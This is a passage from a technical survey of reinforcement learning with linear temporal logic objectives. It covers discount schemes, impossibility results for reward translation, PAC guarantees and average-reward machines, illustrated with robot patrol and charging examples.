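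Without discounting, the update may have many fixed points, so inflated estimates in the goal-state reduction may never fall. Bozkurt and colleagues describe the extreme case where every estimate starts at 1. No update then lowers any of them, and the learner has no reason to prefer one action to another.

It is nevertheless tempting to set $\gamma=1$ and keep only $\gamma_B$ below 1. In the patrol example *loop* would then be worth exactly 1, however long the ring. Several later methods allow this, including the certified version by Hasanbeig and colleagues. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, showed what can go wrong with three states. From the first state, action $\alpha$ leads to an accepting state and action $\beta$ to a non-accepting one, and the run stays in whichever it reaches. The Bellman equations for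 the two final states are

$$V(s_2)=1-\gamma_B+\gamma_BV(s_2),\qquad V(s_3)=V(s_3).$$

The first equation has only one solution, 1, but any number solves the second. If the estimate for $s_3$ is 2, the learner chooses $\beta$ and never satisfies the specification.

Xuan and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, the correct values are the only solution if one also requires the value to be 0 at every state in a recurrent class without accepting states. In their proof, they consider only visits to accepting states. Each visit applies a discount of $\gamma_B$, which makes the values of those states unique, and these determine all the other values.

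A table that starts at zero meets this requirement as long as the policy stays the same, because no reward ever enters a non-accepting class. Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, proved that repeated Bellman updates then converge to the correct values even with $\gamma=1$. If $\varepsilon$ is the smallest positive transition probability and $n'$ is the number of non-accepting states outside the non-accepting classes, the largest error shrinks at least by the factor

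$$1-(1-\gamma_B)\,\varepsilon^{\,n'}$$

every $n'+1$ updates. In their example, with three states, deterministic moves and $\gamma_B=0.99$, this means 1% every three updates, and the actual error soon falls by 1% every two. For larger random environments the bound says very little. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $n'=10$, it guarantees an improvement of one part in a trillion every 11 updates.

This result concerns evaluating one policy with known probabilities. Xuan and Wang leave open whether it extends to Q-learning, where the policy changes during learning and a change can create a new non-accepting class. Suppose a corridor cell has a high value because the robot used to go from there to the charger. If the policy switches to waiting in the corridor, the cell becomes a new non-accepting class. With $\gamma=1$, waiting leaves the cell's value high even though the robot no longer goes to the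 charger. With $\gamma=0.99999$, waiting lowers the value by 0.001% per step. That is enough for the convergence theorem, but the decrease may take a long time to show in a learner's noisy estimates.

### Serving an algorithm with one discount factor

Many existing programs accept only a single constant discount factor. Alur and colleagues proved that a wrapper can make such a program serve any state-dependent discounts. Let $\gamma_{\max}$ be the largest of them. The learner uses $\gamma_{\max}$ everywhere, and the wrapper makes two changes:

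1. At each step from state $s$, it ends the run with probability $1-\Gamma(s)/\gamma_{\max}$, by moving to a new state where all rewards are 0.
2. If the run continues, it multiplies the reward for that step by $\gamma_{\max}/\Gamma(s)$.

To see that this preserves the value of every policy, consider the reward for step $i$. The learner receives it only if the run survives steps 0 to $i$, so its expected contribution is

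$$\gamma_{\max}^{\,i}\;\prod_{j=0}^{i}\frac{\Gamma(s_j)}{\gamma_{\max}}\;\cdot\;\frac{\gamma_{\max}}{\Gamma(s_i)}\,R(s_i)\;=\;R(s_i)\prod_{j=0}^{i-1}\Gamma(s_j),$$

exactly as before. The rescaling compensates for the chance that the run ends before the wrapper can give the reward.

In Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme, $\gamma_{\max}$ is $\gamma$, so only accepting states can end the run. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.99999, an accepting state ends it with a probability of just under 1%, and the reward rises from 0.01 to about 0.0101. This is almost the same as the random-ending version of the goal-state reduction with an ordinary discount added, and the returns are just as noisy.

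### Two grid worlds

In 2019, Bozkurt and colleagues tested the scheme with Q-learning on two grids of 20 cells. The robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Training took 100,000 episodes per task.

In the first task, the robot has to reach a cell labelled $a$ or $b$ and stay there, without ever entering a cell labelled $c$. The automaton has 4 states, so the product has 80. Episodes began in random states and lasted 100 steps. The shortest route from one corner to a safe cell has a 20% risk of slipping into an unsafe one. The learned policy takes a longer route that reaches a safe cell with probability 1, then makes the $\epsilon$-move that matches that cell's label. The learned values estimated the satisfaction probabilities well, except in two cells next to unsafe ones. A run from either of these cells returns 1 with probability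 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and this variance left visible errors in the estimates.

However, this is a reach-and-stay task. A fixed reward with a high enough discount factor would also solve it, so the task doesn't test what the second discount factor is for.

In the second task, a robot in a nursery must endlessly repeat a cycle of checking on a baby and returning to its charger, while avoiding a danger zone. As the robot leaves the baby, it bumps into the wall with probability 0.1, which wakes the baby. The robot must then notify an adult before doing anything else, but it must not bother the adult if the baby is still asleep. The formula has six parts, its automaton has 47 states and the product has 940. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps and started at the charger.

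The learned policy behaves differently in the same cell depending on the automaton's state. On the way from the charger to the baby, the robot steers around the adult. On the way back, it heads for the charger if the baby is asleep and takes the shortest path to the adult if the baby is awake. Bozkurt and colleagues show the policy for the four automaton states the robot visited most. They do not report the policy's overall satisfaction probability or compare it with another method, so the study shows that Q-learning can find sensible behaviour for a complicated formula, but not how close that behaviour is to optimal.

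### Choosing the two numbers

The convergence theorem does not help an engineer choose values for the two discount factors. Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, tried to derive them from properties of the environment. They also generalised the scheme by adding a counter that records how many accepting steps the run has taken, up to a maximum $K$. The reward may depend on the counter but cannot exceed $U$, and after a reward of $r$ the discount is $1-r$. In their experiments the reward rises with the counter in equal steps from 0 to $U$, so a run that accepts a few times and then fails earns little. With $K=0$ the reward is always $U$, and the scheme is the same as Bozkurt and colleagues' with $\gamma_B=1-U$.

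Their guidance uses three expected numbers. Let $c$ be the number of accepting steps that a failing run takes before it settles, $m$ the number of ordinary steps that a satisfying run takes before it settles, and $N$ the number of steps from one acceptance to the next after that. They recommend

$$U=\frac1c,\qquad \gamma=1-\frac{1}{cN+m}.$$

In Shao and Kwiatkowska's example, a robot must eventually stay in cells labelled $a$ and never enter one labelled $c$. One route follows a corridor of nine $a$ cells to a dead end that is not labelled $a$. The other leads to a gate. With probability 0.8, the robot passes through the gate to a distant $a$ cell where it can stay. Otherwise, it is sent to a forbidden cell. In the formulas, $c$ and $m$ are about 10 and $N$ is 1, which gives $U=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.95$. Shao and Kwiatkowska call these values sufficient for optimality.

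With a constant reward, these numbers give the wrong ranking. The nine or so rewards in the corridor are worth at least 0.55 at the start, although that route always fails. The gate is worth at most 0.48, because discounting at $\gamma=0.95$ removes about 40% of the value over the ten steps before the first reward. If the rewards instead rise over the first ten accepting steps, the corridor is worth only about 0.3 and the gate about 0.45, so the ranking is correct. The ranking is also correct with a constant reward at $\gamma=0.99$, the value used in their experiments.

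The recommendation fails because it leaves too much room for error. By Shao and Kwiatkowska's own inequalities, $U=1/c$ allows a failing run to earn more than 0.63, while the recommended $\gamma$ guarantees a satisfying run less than 0.37. In an appendix they add that the formulas assume a gap of about 0.5 between the satisfaction probabilities of the best policy and the next best, but with these bounds even a gap of 1 would not be enough. For a constant reward, the same inequalities yield a safer condition. If $\delta$ is the gap, it suffices that

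$$U c+(1-\gamma)\Big(m+\frac{N}{U}\Big)<\delta,$$

with $c$ taken as the largest value for any inferior policy, and $m$ and $N$ from a best one. One first chooses $U$ small enough to make the first term harmless, and then $\gamma$ close enough to 1 for that $U$. For the gate, $U=0.02$ and $\gamma=0.995$ give $0.2+0.3$, which is below the gap of 0.8.

An engineer rarely knows $c$, $m$ and $N$. Shao and Kwiatkowska suggest bounding $c$ and $m$ by $|S|/p_{\min}$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability, and $N$ by $|S|$. In general these bounds are too low. Suppose a robot must cross ten cells to reach its charger, and at each step it either advances or slips back to the first cell, each with probability ½. It needs 2,046 steps on average, but $|S|/p_{\min}$ is 22. A bound that holds in every environment must allow for times that grow exponentially with the number of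 states, as the factor $\varepsilon^{n'}$ in Xuan and Wang's theorem does.

In practice, learning seems to tolerate a lower $U$ or a higher $\gamma$ better than the opposite changes. Shao and Kwiatkowska tested this on the gate task, starting from $U=0.1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $K=10$, and used PRISM to measure each policy's true satisfaction probability. Learning failed when they raised $U$ to 0.5 or lowered $\gamma$ to 0.9, but lowering $U$ to 0.01 or raising $\gamma$ to 0.995 did no harm. Changing $K$ made little difference.

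They also compared the rising reward with Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme, at $\gamma_B=0.9$ and $\gamma=0.99$, on the gate, an eight-by-eight frozen lake and an office with icy floors, in 100 runs each. Agents learned faster with the rising reward on all three. On the lake, agents using the older scheme had barely begun to improve after 1.2 million steps, while the fastest learners converged after about 150,000, but those also reused each step to update the estimates for every automaton state.

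## What no reward translation can guarantee

In both the goal-state reduction and the two-discount scheme, a safe choice of parameters depends on the unknown transition probabilities. No discounted reward can avoid this dependence, even for a task as simple as "eventually reach the goal".

### A quick gamble and a slow certainty

Suppose a robot chooses between two actions at the start. The action *rush* reaches the goal on the first step with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The action *queue* leads into a corridor, where the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.001 at each step. This takes about 1,000 steps on average, but the robot eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, so *queue* is the right choice.

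Let the reward be 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. Then *rush* is worth 0.9 at every discount factor. If $q$ is the chance of leaving the corridor at each step, *queue* is worth

$$\sum_{i\ge 1}\gamma^i q(1-q)^{i-1}=\frac{q\gamma}{1-(1-q)\gamma}.$$

| Average wait in the corridor | $\gamma=0.99$ | $\gamma=0.999$ | $\gamma=0.99999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
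| 100,000 steps | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, the learner rushes. Raising it to $\gamma=0.99999$ makes the learner queue, but only until the average wait exceeds about 11,000 steps. A designer can raise the discount factor again, but the learner would still rush in some other environment with a longer corridor.

Alur and colleagues proved that every other discounted reward has the same defect as long as the MDP itself stays unchanged. The reward may come from a reward machine or depend on the whole history, provided it stays within fixed bounds, say 0 and 1. In outline, the proof runs as follows:

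1. The designer must choose the reward and $\gamma$ without knowing the probabilities. In one possible environment, *rush* always succeeds and the robot never gets out of the corridor. For the reward to be right there, going straight to the goal must earn more than staying in the corridor forever, by some margin $\varepsilon$.
2. All rewards after step $t$ are together worth at most $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$. Choose $t$ so large that this is below $\varepsilon/2$.
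3. Now give the robot a chance of leaving the corridor, but one so small that it is almost certainly still there after $t$ steps. The value of *queue* then exceeds that of staying forever by little more than $\varepsilon/2$.
4. Finally, let *rush* fail with a tiny probability. Its value hardly drops, so the reward still puts it first, although *queue* now reaches the goal with certainty and *rush* does not.

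The bounds on the reward matter. A reward of $\gamma^{-t}$ for arriving at step $t$ would cancel the discount exactly, but it grows without limit, and no finite reward machine can produce it. With small changes the proof also covers safety formulas. (Limit-average rewards do allow a translation, if the reward function has memory.)

### When the designer knows the environment

The proof works only because the designer doesn't know the environment's transition probabilities. If the designer knew them, they could compute the best policy on the product of the environment and the automaton, then reward the robot for following it. That reward would be correct, but there would be no point in learning from it because the designer would already have the policy.

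Even in a known environment, some tasks cannot be expressed by a Markov reward, which depends only on the current transition. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define one kind of task as a set of acceptable policies, all of which must be optimal, while every other policy must be worse. On a grid where the state is the robot's position, no Markov reward expresses "always move in the same direction" in this sense. A simpler example with two states and two actions shows why. Suppose the task is to choose a different action in each state, which can be done in two ways. If both ways are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so choosing the same action in both states is also optimal.

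A translation may favour one acceptable policy over the others, so a reward for moving left would work for the grid. Memory also helps, because a reward machine that stores the robot's first direction can reward all four policies equally. The theorem about the corridor still holds with either remedy.

Abel and colleagues give a linear program that finds a suitable reward for a known environment, or shows that none exists, in polynomial time. The method also works for a finite list of environments. However, they proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them. In random environments with four states and three actions, Markov rewards failed to express some of the random tasks in nearly every setting, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

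### An arbitrarily small change in a probability

The wrappers in earlier sections also change the MDP, for example by adding a goal state, so the corridor argument doesn't apply to them. A second result from Alur and colleagues does apply. It uses a property they call robustness, which a specification has if the best policy for a slightly wrong model is still nearly best in the true environment. Discounted rewards are robust. At $\gamma=0.99$, for example, steps after the first thousand hardly count, and a small enough error in the model's transition probabilities has little effect before then.

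Safety formulas are not robust to small changes in transition probabilities. Suppose a robot is in a safe cell where *stay* keeps it and *jump* takes it into the danger zone. Always staying satisfies $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{danger}$ with probability 1. Now suppose the probabilities change by some $\delta>0$, however small, so that staying slips into the danger zone with probability $\delta$ at each step, and jumping lands in a permanent shelter with probability $\delta$. Over an endless run, a robot that always stays will eventually slip with probability 1, so the policy that was best now has satisfaction probability 0, the worst possible. The best policy is now to jump at once, which has satisfaction probability $\delta$ but fails with certainty in the original environment.

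Call the two environments $\mathcal M$ and $\mathcal M_\delta$, and suppose a step-wise reduction translates the safety formula into a discounted reward. The reduction is robust if, for every tolerance $\varepsilon$ on satisfaction probability, there is a tolerance $\varepsilon'$ on reward such that every policy within $\varepsilon'$ of the best reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best satisfaction probability. No such reduction exists, even if $\varepsilon'$ may depend on the environment. The wrapper is the same for $\mathcal M$ and $\mathcal M_\delta$ and calls the environment at most once per step, so the two translated problems also differ by at most $\delta$. Because discounted rewards are robust, a policy that is optimal for the translated $\mathcal M_\delta$ is nearly optimal for the translated $\mathcal M$ once $\delta$ is small enough. A robust reduction would have to turn it into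 a policy that is nearly optimal in $\mathcal M$ and therefore almost always stays. This is a contradiction, because the same policy would also have to be optimal in $\mathcal M_\delta$, which requires jumping at once.

Extending the example to exact optimality shows that no fixed step-wise reduction to discounted rewards preserves optimality in every environment, so the earlier schemes cannot avoid their adjustable numbers. For each $\delta$, the translated $\mathcal M_\delta$ has an optimal policy that is positional and never randomises. If the translated problem is finite, there are only finitely many such policies, so one of them is optimal for a sequence of $\delta$ that shrinks to 0. Discounted values vary continuously with the probabilities, so this policy is also optimal for the translated $\mathcal M$. Again it would have to stay in one environment and jump in the other, which no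 single policy can do. Alur and colleagues leave open whether a wrapper that may take any number of environment steps for each step of the learner could be robust, and they point out that a single simulated step might then take arbitrarily long.

For a learner that returns nearly optimal policies, the practical problem appears even where the reward ranks the policies correctly. Take a reward of −1 for entering the danger zone and a discount factor of 0.99. A policy that slips once in a million steps enters the danger zone eventually, with probability 1. Its value is about

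$$-\frac{10^{-6}}{1-0.99}=-0.0001,$$

compared with 0 for a policy that never slips. An algorithm that promises to come within 0.01 of the optimum may return either. Tightening the promise to 0.00001 excludes this policy but not one that slips once in a hundred million steps.

### Two environments that look the same

An algorithm designed for LTL need not use rewards, so it could conceivably still offer a PAC guarantee. Yang and colleagues showed that a PAC algorithm exists for a formula exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies the formula.

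The argument for the negative half uses two environments with the same three states, $g$, $h$ and $q$, and the formula $\mathsf{F}\,h$. The run starts in $g$. In the first environment, action $a_1$ leads to $h$ with probability $p$ and $a_2$ leads to $q$ with probability $p$. Otherwise the run stays in $g$. It can never leave $h$ or $q$. The second environment is the same with the two actions swapped. Always choosing $a_1$ in the first environment, or $a_2$ in the second, satisfies the formula with probability 1.

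Every policy leaves $g$ eventually, and the action that takes it to $h$ in one environment takes it to $q$ in the other. The policy's probabilities of satisfying the specification in the two environments therefore add up to 1. A policy that comes within 0.1 of the optimum in one environment has at most a 10% chance of satisfying it in the other.

Until the learner has seen a run leave $g$, its data look the same in both environments, and in at least one of them it has at most an even chance of returning a good policy. With $N$ samples, the probability of seeing no exit is at least $(1-p)^N$. To keep the failure probability below $\delta$ in both environments, the learner needs

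$$\tfrac12(1-p)^N\le\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta=0.1$ this is 161 samples at $p=0.01$, about 1,600 at $p=0.001$ and 1.6 million at $p=10^{-6}$. The number of states and actions does not change with $p$, so no bound that depends only on those, the formula and the two tolerances can be large enough for every $p$. A simulator that can start from any state would not help, because the bound already allows for one.

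The same pair of environments works for other formulas with different labels. For the patrol's $\mathsf{GF}\,\mathit{charge}$, $g$ and $h$ have chargers but $q$ does not. The robot charges at every step while it waits in $g$, and whether the run satisfies the formula depends only on where the robot goes next. This works because the verdict on the waiting run can still be reversed after any number of steps. Yang and colleagues proved that every LTL formula without a finite horizon has such a run, though the general construction replaces the three states with chains and cycles of states.

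Alur and colleagues proved a narrower result at about the same time, for safety formulas as a class. Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed, with probability 0.9, to output at most $N$ bad policies. Take two environments that differ in which action can slip, with slips so rare that $2N+1$ samples contain none with probability at least 0.9. In each environment, there is then a probability of at least 0.8 that no slip occurs in those samples and most of the algorithm's policies are good. Without a slip, the algorithm behaves identically in both environments, but no policy is good in both. The two events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Since they add up to at least 1.6, no algorithm can meet the guarantee in both environments.

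Yang and colleagues tested existing methods by running all fifteen combinations of five reward schemes with three learning algorithms: Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. The reward schemes were the fixed reward at accepting steps, the goal-state reduction, its two revisions, and the two discount factors. In the three-state environment, they varied $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000, and estimated how often each method came within 0.1 of the optimum. For every $p$, this frequency rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grew, and smaller values of $p$ required more samples. A grid world in which the robot often fails to move showed the same pattern. A user who doesn't know $p$ can't tell which curve applies. The experiments illustrate the theorem on two small problems and test only methods that nobody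 had claimed to be PAC.

### Knowing the smallest probability

The two-environment argument works only if $p$ can be arbitrarily small. It no longer applies if an engineer knows that every possible transition has probability at least $p_{\min}$. With $p_{\min}=0.01$, for example, trying an action 688 times in a state will reveal any given possible transition with probability at least 0.999.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) bases its PAC algorithm, ω-PAC, on a related quantity, the $\varepsilon$-recurrence time. (Omega-regular objectives are a somewhat larger class than LTL formulas, and Büchi automata can express all of them.) The $\varepsilon$-recurrence time $T$ of a policy is the number of steps after which, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the run has visited every state of some recurrent class at least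 twice. By then the run has almost certainly shown its long-term behaviour. The $\varepsilon$-recurrence time of an MDP is the largest $T$ over all deterministic positional policies.

The algorithm keeps a model of the product MDP. It treats a state-action pair as known once it has tried the pair $k$ times, and until then it assumes that the pair leads straight to permanent success. It computes the best policy for this optimistic model, follows it for $T$ steps from the start, and updates the model. The optimism draws the policy towards pairs it hasn't tried enough. When the current policy can reach only known pairs within $T$ steps, the algorithm stops. With probability at least $1-\delta$ the result is within $6\varepsilon$ of the best satisfaction probability, if

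$$k=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(2|S||A|/\delta)}{2}\left(\frac{|S|\,T}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\right\rceil.$$

The total number of samples grows like $|S|^3|A|T^3/\varepsilon^4$, up to logarithmic factors, which is polynomial but has large constants. In one experiment, a robot on a small grid with a trap had to keep visiting two cells. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, and $T$ was 19. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, the formula requires about 71 million tries of each state-action pair to guarantee a policy within 0.3 of the optimum. The run took about 40 minutes, and Perez and colleagues always got an optimal policy. The bound is probably far from tight, since a much smaller $k$ was usually enough on a chain of eight states.

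The algorithm also has to be given $T$, which an engineer is no more likely to know than the transition probabilities. Perez and colleagues bound it using $p_{\min}$:

$$T\le 2|S|\,\frac{\log(\varepsilon/2)}{\log\big(1-p_{\min}^{|S|}\big)}.$$

For the grid, where $p_{\min}$ is 0.2, this gives about 22 billion steps instead of 19, and the sample bound contains the cube of that number.

The same knowledge would in principle be enough to choose $\zeta$ in the goal-state reduction. From any state, a run settles within $|S|$ steps with probability at least $p_{\min}^{|S|}$, so it takes at most $|S|/p_{\min}^{|S|}$ accepting transitions on average before it settles. Setting $1-\zeta=\varepsilon\,p_{\min}^{|S|}/|S|$ therefore keeps the undeserved credit of every policy below $\varepsilon$. For a product of the grid's size, $1-\zeta\approx 1.7\times10^{-11}$, and a satisfying run would take about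 60 billion accepting transitions on average to reach its reward.

Earlier algorithms made other assumptions. Fu and Topcu's 2014 algorithm must be given the possible transitions, and Voloshin and colleagues' 2022 algorithm needs both $p_{\min}$ and a simulator that can start from any state. Ashok and colleagues' 2019 algorithm for reachability instead stops when its time budget runs out and reports how far its policy may be from the best. The reported distance can be as large as 1, a bound that every policy satisfies.

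Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, bound the losses during learning. If $v^*$ is the best satisfaction probability and $v_k$ that of the policy in episode $k$, the regret after $K$ episodes is

$$R(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(v^*-v_k).$$

Their algorithm also needs $p_{\min}$. It first explores until it has identified, with high confidence, which transitions are possible. These transitions determine the end components in which a run can succeed, so the exact probabilities aren't needed to find them. The algorithm must then reach one of these components and avoid the ones that fail. In each episode it computes the best policy for the most favourable transition probabilities compatible with its data, and follows that policy until it succeeds or a deadline passes. The regret over $K$ episodes grows like $\sqrt K$ up to logarithmic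 factors, so the average regret per episode tends to 0.

Learning can stop once the bound on the average loss is small enough, but this may take many episodes. For a product with 12 states, 4 actions and deadlines of at most 20 steps, the first term of the bound alone stays above 0.1 per episode for about 18 billion episodes. Actual learning is much faster. On a grid world with a goal and cells to avoid, the algorithm converged in fewer episodes than ω-PAC.

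Both algorithms build a model of the environment and plan in it. They restore a guarantee for LTL, but not by giving rewards to an arbitrary learner.

### Setting a deadline

The positive half of Yang and colleagues' theorem offers a way to keep the guarantee without knowing anything about the probabilities. If a formula has a horizon of $H$ steps, one can give a reward of 1 when its finite automaton accepts and use a known PAC algorithm for rewards over $H$ steps. The number of samples is then of the order

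$$\Big(\frac{|S||A|H^3}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{|S|^2|A|H^4}{\varepsilon}\Big)\log\frac1\delta,$$

where $|S|$ counts the states of the product. The patrol requirement might become "charge at least once in every 100 steps, for the first 10,000 steps, and stay out of the danger zone until then".

The engineer has to choose these numbers, and the guarantee doesn't apply after step 10,000. Making the horizon ten times as long multiplies the two terms by 1,000 and 10,000. LTL also has no compact way to write such deadlines. "$a$ holds for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of 100 terms, and in the worst case the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Specification languages with built-in time bounds make the formulas shorter.

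Reinterpreting the original formula on finite runs changes its meaning. In the usual logic for finite runs, $\mathsf{GF}\,\mathit{charge}$ and $\mathsf{FG}\,\mathit{charge}$ both mean that the robot is at the charger on the last step, so a robot that goes to the charger only at the end would satisfy both.

### Discounting the logic

Instead of cutting the run off, one can let the distant future fade. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, do this with a logic that Almagor, Boker and Kupferman had introduced for verification. A formula no longer has to be true or false of a run, and gets a value between 0 and 1. With a discount $\lambda<1$:

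- $\mathsf{F}_\lambda\,a$ has the value $\lambda^n$ if $a$ first holds at step $n$, and 0 if it never holds.
- $\mathsf{G}_\lambda\,a$ has the value $1-\lambda^n$ if $a$ first fails at step $n$, and 1 if it never fails.
- Negation turns a value $v$ into $1-v$, "or" takes the larger of two values, and "and" takes the smaller.

Under these rules, the value of a run for $\mathsf{G}_\lambda\mathsf{F}_\lambda\,\mathit{charge}$ depends on its worst gap between visits to the charger. A gap of $m$ steps that begins at step $n$ limits the value to $1-\lambda^n(1-\lambda^m)$, and the run's value is the lowest of these limits. In the patrol example with $\lambda=0.99$, *loop* starts with a gap of ten steps, so its value is $0.99^{10}\approx0.90$. A successful *gamble* gets 0.99 and a failed one gets 0, for an average of 0.495. The discounted formula therefore ranks *loop* first, because visits to the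 charger no longer add up as they did under the fixed reward, which favored the gamble at every discount factor. But the ranking still depends on the length of the route. With a ring of 100 cells, the value of *loop* drops to 0.37 and the gamble ranks first.

The logic admits a PAC algorithm because late events have little effect on the value. Two runs that agree for $\log\varepsilon/\log\lambda$ steps differ in value by at most $\varepsilon$, so it is enough to solve a problem with a finite horizon. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.99$, that horizon is 459 steps. The algorithm in the proof shows that a guarantee is possible, but it is impractical because it stores every label seen so far as part of the state, which makes the number of states grow exponentially with the horizon.

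If all operators in the formula have the same discount, there is a more practical reward translation. Alur and colleagues construct a reward machine whose discounted sum equals the value of the formula on every run, so any algorithm for discounted rewards can use it. The construction starts with the innermost parts of the formula and works outward. For a single proposition $a$, the machine gives a reward of $1-\lambda$ at every step if $a$ holds at the start, for a discounted total of 1, and otherwise gives 0. For a negation, it replaces each reward $c$ with $1-\lambda-c$. For "or", it runs the machines for both parts side by side, gives the larger of their two totals, and tracks the difference between them. From step $n$ on, the machine with the smaller total can add at most $\lambda^n$. Once the difference is at least that large, the combined machine stops running the one that is behind,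 which keeps the number of states finite.

When a formula uses different discounts, an optimal policy may need unlimited memory. In Alur and colleagues' example, the agent waits in a first state for a random time and then decides how long to stay in a second. The longer the first wait, the longer it should stay, so it needs a counter with no upper limit.

The theorem about the corridor still holds, because this machine is exact for a different specification. The discounted formula $\mathsf{G}_\lambda\,a\wedge\mathsf{F}_\lambda\,\neg a$ requires $a$ to hold always and also to fail at some time. No run satisfies the original LTL formula, yet at $\lambda=0.99$ a run in which $a$ first fails after 69 steps gets a value of about 0.5. Late failures barely lower the value. A robot that charges at every step until step 500 and then stops for good violates $\mathsf{GF}\,\mathit{charge}$, but its discounted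 value is 0.99, the same as if it had charged forever and higher than that of the reliable loop.

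## Average reward with memory

The limit-average reward does not depend on any finite part of a run, so it does not favour early rewards as the discounted sum does. This suits temporal logic, where formulas such as $\mathsf{GF}\,\mathit{charge}$ set no deadlines.

Averaging removes the preference for charging early, but the learner still prefers to charge often, so the choice of which steps earn the reward still matters. If the patrolling robot gets 1 for every accepting transition, *loop* averages 0.1 per step. *Gamble* averages 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so its expected average is 0.5 and the learner chooses it.

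### Machines that read only labels

When a single event decides whether the task is satisfied, a reward machine with two states is enough. For "eventually reach the goal", it gives 0 per step until the goal's label appears and 1 per step from then on. A run that reaches the goal has an average of 1 however late it arrives, and any other run has an average of 0, so the expected average is exactly the satisfaction probability. In the example with the slow corridor, *queue* scores 1 and *rush* scores 0.9, however long the wait. For a safety formula, the machine gives 1 per step until the first violation and 0 afterwards. Alur and colleagues call such machines abstract because they read only the labels. The same machine therefore works in every environment.

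No abstract machine works for $\mathsf{GF}\,\mathit{charge}$. For example, a machine that gives 1 at every step if the robot has charged within the last ten steps works in the patrol example, where *loop* averages 1 and *gamble* averages ½. But on a ring of 100 cells, *loop* earns the reward on only ten steps in every hundred, so it averages 0.1 and *gamble* again has the higher average.

The proof by Alur and colleagues extends this to all abstract machines. A machine has finitely many states, so it ends up in a cycle whether it reads *charge* forever or empty labels forever. The charging cycles must have a higher average reward than the empty ones. Otherwise the machine would fail in an environment where the robot chooses between always charging and never charging. Since there are finitely many cycles, the difference is at least some $\varepsilon>0$.

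Now suppose the robot charges once, goes through an empty cycle $m$ times, and repeats this forever. (The machine always has an empty cycle it can return to after reading *charge*.) This run satisfies the formula, but for large $m$ its average is at most $\varepsilon/2$ above that of never charging. A gamble that leads to constant charging with probability just below 1 therefore earns more, although it can fail.

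This leaves open whether a translation could build a different machine for each environment and let it read the environment's states as well as the labels.

### Why the automaton's memory is not enough

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, proved that such a translation exists and showed that it needs memory, even in a fully known environment. In their example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. It can stay where it is or drive to the station and back. A car that visits once and then stays put forever has the same average reward as a car that never visits, because both averages equal the reward for staying put. A reward that depends only on the current transition therefore can't distinguish the two.

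An automaton that counts visits would solve this problem, but a second example shows that the automaton's state is not enough in general. Here it is in the form of a robot that must charge infinitely often. At its dock, the robot has three actions:

- *Call* rings for an unreliable lift. If the lift comes, it takes the robot up to a charger and then back to the dock. If not, the robot stays at the dock.
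- *Gamble* leads either to a cell with its own charger, where the robot stays, or to a dead end.
- *Rest* keeps the robot at the dock.

Suppose the lift is broken and the gamble never fails. The robot should gamble, so a step at the gamble's charger must earn more than a step spent calling the lift. Now suppose the lift sometimes comes and the gamble sometimes fails. If both probabilities are small enough, the average rewards hardly change, so the reward still favors the gamble. But calling the lift repeatedly is now certain to satisfy the formula, while gambling might not. The automaton for this formula needs only one state, so letting the reward depend on that state doesn't help.

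### Recording the transitions

A designer who knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are, can use a graph algorithm to find the accepting end components of the product, where every successful run must settle. Rewarding every step inside such a component would also reward runs that fail the specification. For example, the dock and the upstairs charger form an accepting end component, but a robot can stay in it and rest forever.

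Le and colleagues therefore use minimal components, in which each state has exactly one permitted action. A run that stays in a minimal component and always takes the permitted action will, with probability 1, visit every part of it infinitely often, including the accepting part. In the lift example, the permitted action at the dock is *call*. The machine gives 1 for every step from a state in a minimal component, but gives 0 forever after the robot takes a different action there. If components overlap, the machine uses the first one on a fixed list. In the patrol example, the ring is a minimal component, so *loop* earns 1 at every step inside it instead of every tenth step. Its average reward is 1, compared with ½ for *gamble*.

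If the designer doesn't know the possible transitions, the machine has to collect them during the run. Its state then consists of the automaton's state, a flag that is up or down, and the set $E$ of product transitions seen so far. The machine treats $E$ as the complete list of possible transitions and looks for minimal accepting components in it. It follows three rules:

1. The reward is 1 if the flag is up and the current state lies in one of these components, and 0 otherwise.
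2. The flag goes down if the robot takes an action that the component does not permit and the resulting transition is already in $E$.
3. A transition that is not yet in $E$ joins it, and the flag goes up again if it was down.

For the robot at the dock, this has the following results:

| What happens | Component found | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| The robot always calls, but the lift never comes | None | 0 |
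| The robot always calls, and the lift comes now and then | Dock and upstairs charger, with *call* | 1 |
| The robot uses the lift once, then rests forever | The same, but the flag goes down | 0 |
| The robot gambles and reaches the charger | That charger's cell | 1 |
| The robot gambles and reaches the dead end | None | 0 |

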